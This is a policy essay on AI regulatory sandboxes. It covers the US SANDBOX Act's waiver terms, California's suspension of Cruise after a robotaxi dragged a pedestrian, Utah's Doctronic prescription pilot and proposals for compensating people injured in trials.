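*S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025*, the copy of the bill in the AGORA policy database, includes the full provisions on ending a waiver. Each waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. The director "shall grant" a renewal unless circumstances have materially changed or the company is breaching its agreement and cannot fix the breach. The director could revoke a waiver early only for a breach, after giving the company at least 30 days to correct it. If a product hurt people while the company was complying with its agreement, the director would have no explicit ground for revoking the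 waiver. An agreement could provide one by setting a limit on harm, but the bill does not require such a limit.

An agency could arguably penalise a company as soon as it breaks the terms, because the company is protected from enforcement only while it complies. But the waiver itself would last for at least those 30 days, so the James Madison Institute, which supports the bill, is partly right to say that the company loses its protection immediately.

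Under the bill, companies would have to report harm to a consumer's health or safety within 72 hours of the incident, so a company could miss the deadline before it learns of the harm. The word "consumer" is a more serious problem, because it would probably exclude a pedestrian like Elaine Herzberg. The bill also doesn't require a pause or any other consequence after a report.

Other provisions are better. Companies would have to state publicly that the product was under test and what risks the agency had identified, which is more than Doctronic must tell its patients. OSTP would report to Congress every year on harms and the number of consumers affected. But OSTP's director would write this report and also send Congress an annual list of rules to repeal or amend. Congress could adopt the list by simple majorities, without the delays that stop most bills. One official could therefore propose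 a waiver, override the agency that refused it, renew it, report on its results and recommend making it permanent.

### The case for overriding cautious agencies

Supporters of exemptions begin by arguing that existing rules are old. R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* cites a 2017 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, which found that 68 per cent of federal regulations had never been updated. This helps their case less than it seems to, because a sound rule may not need updating. But some rules clearly do, such as vehicle standards that assume a human driver.

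The better argument for deadlines and appeals is that officials are blamed more for harmful approvals than for harmful delays. Officials who approve a product that kills someone can expect hearings and lawsuits. If they delay a product that would have saved lives, nobody can name the people who died waiting, and the officials face no consequences. Agencies will therefore tend to be too cautious, even when everyone in them is sensible. A deadline creates a consequence for delay, and an appeal to someone with a wider view can correct the bias.

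This is a good argument for the deadline but a weaker one for the override, because an agency that has refused with reasons has not delayed. OSTP would also have the opposite bias, toward approval, since it would get credit for new products while the agency dealt with the injuries. Nabil (2025) adds in *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* that OSTP lacks the enforcement powers and specialist knowledge of regulators like the FDA.

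Nabil, who works for the pro-market National Taxpayers Union Foundation, supports sandboxes in general, but his criticisms overlap with those of the bill's opponents on the left. He fears that, without clear criteria for admission, waivers will go to well-connected firms while their competitors still have to obey the rule. Goodwin, in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, likewise calls the exemptions a way to hand out political favours. The Writers Guild of America West, a screenwriters' union, objects that a decade is far longer than any pilot could need.

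Even the preserved right to sue may protect people less than it seems. Kraus reports that the US Chamber of Commerce, which backs the bill, wants to relax the requirement that lenders explain why they refused someone credit. An applicant who receives a vaguer explanation can still sue for discrimination but may never learn that they have grounds to.

The bill has made no visible progress. In June 2026, Congress Docket's *S. 2750 SANDBOX Act* showed no action since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Cruz introduced it. In September, the Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* still attacked it as a mechanism for broad deregulation. The Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and Cruz will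 lose the committee chair, his main source of control over it. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects pressure for stricter AI rules, though any such rules would have to survive a presidential veto.

The idea may outlast the bill. In March 2026 Mike Lee, a Republican senator from Utah, proposed a similar programme under the White House office that reviews regulations, according to Congress.wiki's *PIONEER Act*. A cryptocurrency bill, the CLARITY Act, has included "AI Innovation Labs" for financial firms. Americans for Financial Reform's *Letters to Congress* (2026) reports that 78 organisations asked the Senate in the summer to remove them.

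### How California suspended Cruise

California divided power over robotaxis between two agencies. In August 2023 its utilities commission allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued the permits to operate without a driver and could suspend them if the cars were unsafe or the company misrepresented their safety.

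On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran her over before stopping. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the robotaxi started to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order, the video they saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV heard about the dragging from another government agency. It asked for the full video, received it on 13 October, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October with immediate effect.

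The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for the company, gave a more favorable account. It found that Cruise's staff had meant to play the whole video, but that a bad internet connection had probably prevented officials from seeing it properly. The firm did not find that Cruise had intended to deceive them. But the staff knew about the dragging and did not mention it, so even on this account Cruise relied on a video that was not playing properly to show its regulator the most important fact about the crash. Cruise also left the dragging out of a report to the federal road safety agency. In November 2024 it admitted that the report was false and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000.

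The suspension came 22 days after the crash and 11 days after the DMV received the full video. That is quick for a government agency, but Cruise's driverless cars were carrying passengers the whole time. The company later recalled 950 cars to correct the software, so the fault was not confined to one vehicle. Pausing the service on the first day until officials had examined the car's records would have protected other pedestrians with little downside.

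### What a company gains by staying quiet

Officials can apply a stopping rule only to the incidents they learn about. If California had required a pause after any serious injury that a robotaxi caused or made worse, officials would probably still have let Cruise's fleet keep driving, because Cruise first said that a human driver had caused the crash and that its robotaxi had braked.

A strict rule can discourage honesty, because it gives a company more to lose by reporting an incident. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pause costs a company $10 million and that officials have a one in four chance of discovering a concealed incident, in which case the company bears the cost of the pause plus a fine. Concealment is cheaper on average unless the fine exceeds $30 million, since 0.25 × ($10 million + $30 million) = $10 million. If officials discover half of concealed incidents, a fine of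 just over $10 million is enough. Losing a permit can cost more than any fine, as Cruise found, but a company that conceals an incident faces that loss only if somebody discovers the concealment.

Better detection is therefore more practical than enormous fines, which a start-up might be unable to pay. An authority could require cars to send it their recordings automatically after any collision, before the company has prepared its account. It could also ask police and hospitals to report to it directly. A company that reports a fault promptly should get a quick decision about restarting, so that it loses less by being honest.

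### Who should be able to stop a trial

The arrangements described so far divide the work differently.

| | Drug trial | Doctronic in Utah | SANDBOX Act | Cruise in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants permission | Regulator and ethics board | AI policy office and licensing division | Agencies, or OSTP on appeal | DMV and utilities commission |
| Who reviews results | Independent committee | Mainly the company and the AI policy office | OSTP, mostly from company reports | The two agencies, mostly from company reports |
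| Who can end it | Sponsor, regulator or ethics board | Either side | OSTP, for an uncorrected breach | DMV, if the cars were unsafe or the company misrepresented their safety |

An independent evaluator with direct access to the data would come closest to a data monitoring committee, and Utah plans to use outside evaluators to vet new proposals. But if evaluators depend on the company or the AI office for their next contract, they have a reason to please it. To avoid this, the authority could pay them from a fee charged to every applicant and let a body outside the programme appoint them. Evaluators would also need a way to report concerns without going through the company. In March 2021 the monitoring committee for AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine warned US officials that the 79 per cent efficacy the company had announced might be based on outdated data. The officials made the warning public,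 and within days the company revised the figure to 76 per cent.

Some critics would rather give a professional body a veto. A veto would have let Utah's Medical Licensing Board suspend Doctronic's pilot, but physicians were still approving every prescription at that stage. Professionals also have an interest in keeping work for themselves. In North Carolina, a state board made up mostly of dentists ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, and in 2015 the US Supreme Court held that the board was not immune from competition law. It would be safer to let a professional body pause a trial for, say, 30 days on stated safety grounds, after which an independent panel would decide whether it could resume.

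An exemption with automatic expiry ends unless somebody makes a case for renewing it, so nobody has to admit a mistake to end it. Nabil recommends one to two years for AI sandboxes, with extensions of only a few months. A fixed date may cut off patients who have come to rely on the service, so the authority can close the service to new patients on that date and give existing ones time to find a doctor. Renewal can also become a formality, as it would under the SANDBOX Act, which would require the director to justify refusing it.

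Publishing results lets outsiders check the authority's judgement, but the Contrave trial shows that early figures can mislead people and ruin the research. Companies also worry about trade secrets. Steptoe's *A Proposed Framework for Enforcement Discretion Could Significantly Advance Deployment of AI*, a law firm's analysis of the SANDBOX Act, warns that a company might have to go to court to keep sensitive parts of its application confidential. The number of people a product has hurt is not a trade secret, however, and the authority can avoid most of this conflict by promptly publishing serious injuries and the number of cases, while leaving comparisons between treatments with the monitoring committee until the planned analysis.

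All these measures work better if the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the trial to continue. The company has the data and chose to run the trial, so gaps in the evidence should count against it. It need not prove that its system is safe, since nobody can do that from a small trial and demanding certainty would deprive patients of useful services. To continue at the same scale, it could show that it had followed up its patients and stayed within limits set beforehand. To treat more people or reduce human review, it should have to produce stronger evidence. Under this standard, Doctronic could probably have kept renewing prescriptions with a physician's approval, but its results from those renewals would not have been enough to let the software act alone.

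## Who pays when a trial causes harm

A trial can injure people before anyone has reason to stop it. The compensation they receive depends partly on what the exemption has removed. A company that breaks a rule may be fined, and a professional may lose a licence. Both threats encourage care, as does the threat of being sued for damages, but only a civil liability claim compensates the injured person.

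| | EU sandbox | EU test outside a sandbox | Doctronic in Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | Suspended if the company follows the plan and official guidance in good faith | Still possible | None for renewals that follow the agreement |
| Professional discipline | Left to other laws | Left to other laws | None for the named physician who relies on the software |
| Civil liability | Kept | Kept | Kept |

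### When the company followed the plan

The EU's AI Act suspends fines for companies that accept supervision in a sandbox, but Article 57(12) keeps them liable for damage their experiments cause to third parties. Companies that run tests outside a sandbox under Article 60 are also liable, and they get no relief from fines.

These articles preserve claims available under other laws but create no new ones. Many of those laws require the injured person to prove fault, usually that the company was careless. Tran points out in *Who Foots the Bill?* (2025) that proving carelessness often depends on showing that the company broke a rule. Suppose software in a British pilot reads a scan alone and misses a tumour. The hospital's failure to have a professional interpret the scan would normally be strong evidence of carelessness, but in the pilot the government has approved that arrangement.

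Enforcement forbearance should leave a patient better placed than a waiver, because the patient can still argue that the company broke the rule. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic preserves every legal remedy while also treating the software as complying with certain telehealth duties if it follows the company's workflow, so each side would have a clause to rely on in court. Stanford law professor Michelle Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled whether the company is responsible for mistakes as a doctor would be, mostly because the question has not come before them.

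*Strict liability* removes the need to prove carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies it to software that goes on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The injured person must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, though courts can presume either in some technically complex cases. A company can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country has removed that defence. Trials are run partly to find unknown defects, so people injured by such a defect could be left without compensation.

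### Doctronic's terms of service

A company's contract with its users can take away remedies that the exemption left in place. Doctronic, for example, asserted in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that its services created no doctor–patient relationship. The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. For a patient who paid $4 a month, the limit would have been $200, even if the harm was a stroke.

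A court might have refused to enforce these terms, but a patient who read them might never have consulted a lawyer. American rules for federally regulated research forbid consent forms that ask volunteers to waive their legal rights, or appear to, or that release the researchers from liability for negligence.

In May 2026, four months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice disclaimer, stop denying a doctor–patient relationship for renewals, and exclude renewals from the cap. A June version of Doctronic's *Terms of Service* included all three changes. The current version also treats each renewal as the practice of medicine by the physician named on it, even if that physician never reviewed it. The patient therefore has an identifiable doctor to sue, though it may be hard to show that a doctor who never saw the case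 was careless.

However, Doctronic has replaced the $200 cap with one that limits its total liability for renewals to its insurance coverage, and the terms do not disclose that amount. If the total covers all patients together, a single software fault could exhaust it. If the limit were $1 million, for example, 20 seriously injured patients would receive an average of $50,000 each. Something similar happened in a 2006 drug trial in London, where six healthy volunteers suffered organ failure after receiving TGN1412, an experimental antibody. TeGenero, the small German company that developed it, had £2 million of insurance for the trial and became insolvent within months.

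Doctronic's terms still exclude "consequential" damages, which its lawyers might argue include lost earnings. The terms also send most disputes to private arbitration and bar class actions. Patients can opt out only by writing to an address in San Francisco within 30 days of registering or accepting the terms, but someone with a 90-day supply may fall ill after that. The bar on class actions matters because a software fault can harm many people slightly, and few of them would bring a claim alone over a week of dizziness. The terms bind only users, so the trial's patients have a weaker remedy than outsiders such as a pedestrian hit by a wrongly medicated driver, who can sue in court without any cap on damages.

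The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now tells the public that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure themselves. Doctronic's signed agreement contains neither condition, only a general requirement to have adequate financial resources, and neither appears in the Office's list of later changes to the contract. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy covering the AI, according to Fortune (2026). But the state should have required such a policy from the start and set a minimum amount of coverage. Self-insurance, in which a company promises to pay claims from its own funds, is worth little if a start-up fails.

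### The argument for no-fault compensation

Under *no-fault compensation*, a fund pays injured people without requiring them to show that anyone did wrong. The argument for using it in AI trials is this:

1. The public gains from the knowledge that a trial produces.
2. A few people bear the injuries.
3. Those who gain from a trial should share the losses it imposes on a few.
4. Injured people often cannot prove fault when the company kept to an approved plan.

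They should therefore receive compensation without having to prove fault.

A taxpayer might object that the company gains most from a trial, since it ends up with a tested product. That is a good reason to make companies pay into the fund, but not to leave injured people without compensation.

The third premise is more controversial, because society benefits from many risky activities without compensating everyone they injure, and Doctronic's patients got a cheap renewal in return for the risk. But here an authority removed a protection partly to obtain the knowledge, the patients did not learn of this, and bystanders bore the risk without getting a renewal.

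Tran proposes a state-backed fund, modelled on programmes for people injured by vaccines, that would operate alongside companies' liability. Tran argues that the state shares responsibility for the risk because it designs the sandbox and supervises the testing. None of the five sandboxes that Tran compares clearly makes the government liable, and Utah's law expressly rules out such liability, as FindLaw's *Utah Code § 13-72-302* shows. Utah could still have negotiated restitution for patients, because an exemption agreement may cover restitution to users, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, but Doctronic's agreement has no such term.

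The legal scholar Jon Truby and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite in 2022, arguing that liability should begin only after testing. They feared that strict liability would discourage innovation, especially by small companies, and wanted the sandbox to be a safe place for companies to test products. Tran shares the concern about small companies but would have the state help pay for injuries. Postponing liability would leave the loss with the injured person, much as the Right to Try Act does for dying patients.

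### Moral hazard, cost and causation

*Moral hazard* is the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay for the harm. Postponing liability creates it directly, and a public fund can create it too. Tran answers that compensating victims and deterring carelessness are separate tasks, so the state can compensate victims and still punish careless companies. But a sandbox often suspends the fines. If the state also takes over compensation, a careless company risks little beyond its reputation and its place in the programme. The fund should therefore pay the patient promptly, then recover the money from any company that departed from the plan, hid a problem or ignored a warning.

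The cost of compensation depends on how safe the system is. Suppose, using invented figures, that the average award is $200,000. If the software causes one serious injury in 100,000 renewals, the fund needs $2 per renewal, half of what Doctronic charges. At one injury in 1,000, it needs $200 per renewal, and Doctronic could not afford to continue the service. That expense is not a reason to reject compensation, because without it patients would bear the same cost. A levy that companies could afford only if their software was safe would also give them a reason to make it safer.

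However, a new trial is too small to support its own fund. If Doctronic's first 1,250 patients each paid for one renewal, the company would collect $5,000, far less than one serious injury might cost. Several trials would have to share a fund, and the state's backing would matter most in the early years. The American vaccine programme spreads its costs by taxing each dose 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents.

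Even when patients don't have to prove fault, causation can be hard to establish. Suppose that among 1,000 patients taking a blood thinner, six would have a serious bleed under usual care and ten do when software renews the drug. The software caused four extra bleeds, but nobody can tell which four, so each of the ten patients has a 40 per cent chance of being one of them. Civil courts generally require a probability above 50 per cent, so all ten could lose. A fund with the same standard would pay nobody. If it paid all ten in full, it would also cover six bleeds that the software did not cause. It could instead pay each patient 40 per cent of their loss. The total would then match the harm the software did, but the four people it injured would get too little. This method also needs a comparison group, which many AI pilots lack.

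The main American programme for vaccine injuries has a table of injuries and presumes that the vaccine caused any listed injury that appears within a set time after vaccination. Utah could write a similar table for prescription renewals because the drugs' side effects are well known. The table might list a serious bleed within 30 days of a renewal that the software approved without the required laboratory results. A table would be harder to write for an AI therapist, and without one a fund may help few people. A separate American programme for Covid vaccine injuries has no table for them, and it has rejected most of the claims it has decided, many for missed deadlines, missing records or insufficient proof.

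Tran also hopes that public funding could address wider harms, such as disinformation and the loss of privacy. Individual awards are poorly suited to these harms because it is hard to say who lost what. The proposal is strongest for physical injuries and measurable financial losses. It also answers Truby's concern better than postponing liability does, because a small company can pay a levy for predictable protection while injured people still receive some compensation.

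### What injured research volunteers receive

The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation of 2014 requires each member state to ensure that insurance, a guarantee or an equivalent arrangement covers damage to volunteers in drug trials, in proportion to the risk. Researchers must explain this arrangement before volunteers consent. The AI Act of 2024 requires neither insurance nor an explanation of compensation for real-world tests. Someone injured in such a test may therefore have a valid claim against a company that cannot pay it.

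US law imposes no general duty to compensate injured research volunteers. Researchers must tell volunteers about compensation, but they can do so by saying that there is none. A volunteer can sue for negligence, but someone injured by an unexpected side effect in a carefully run trial usually cannot show that anyone was negligent. In 2011 a presidential bioethics commission concluded that injured volunteers should not have to pay for their care and asked the government to study a national compensation system, but Congress has not created one.

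American medicine is therefore a poor model for compensation. A Doctronic patient, who can sue a named physician and an insured company, may be more likely to receive compensation than a volunteer in some drug trials. But the volunteer at least learns before joining that there may be none.

### Correction, care and disclosure

People harmed by a trial may need a wrong decision corrected more urgently than they need money, because the decision can go on causing harm until somebody corrects it. Article 60 of the AI Act requires that people can reverse a system's decisions, but a single reversal is not enough if the same fault has affected others. If Doctronic finds that its software ignored signs of kidney disease in one patient, it should search its logs for every similar renewal. A lender that wrongly refuses someone a loan should reassess the application and correct any record it has sent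 to other lenders. If the applicant has already lost the house they wanted to buy, compensation may be the only remedy left.

A patient who has taken the wrong drug may also need tests or hospital treatment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that Doctronic's doctors will follow up with patients as needed, and that patients in any active pilot can request a free consultation with a physician at any hour. Neither commitment covers a hospital bill. Doctronic should pay for necessary treatment at once and dispute responsibility later, because a patient may need urgent care before an arbitrator can rule.

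None of this helps people who do not know that the trial harmed them. FindLaw's *Utah Code § 13-72-304* requires companies in Utah's programme to report harm to consumers to the Office immediately. Doctronic must also send the Office a final report on injuries and lawsuits. But its agreement does not require it to tell the patient, who may blame a fall on old age. In Utah, a malpractice claim generally expires two years after the patient discovers the injury, and no later than four years after the mistake, so a patient who is not told could lose the claim. The agreement also does not require Doctronic to give patients a medical record, so the company should give an injured patient its log of the decision along with an explanation.

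Lawsuits fell after the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims had fallen by about a third and lawsuits by about two-thirds. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not explain the whole decline, but disclosure did not bring the large increase in lawsuits that companies may fear. After a software error, the company should tell everyone the fault affected, including people who feel well, because they may still be taking the tablets.
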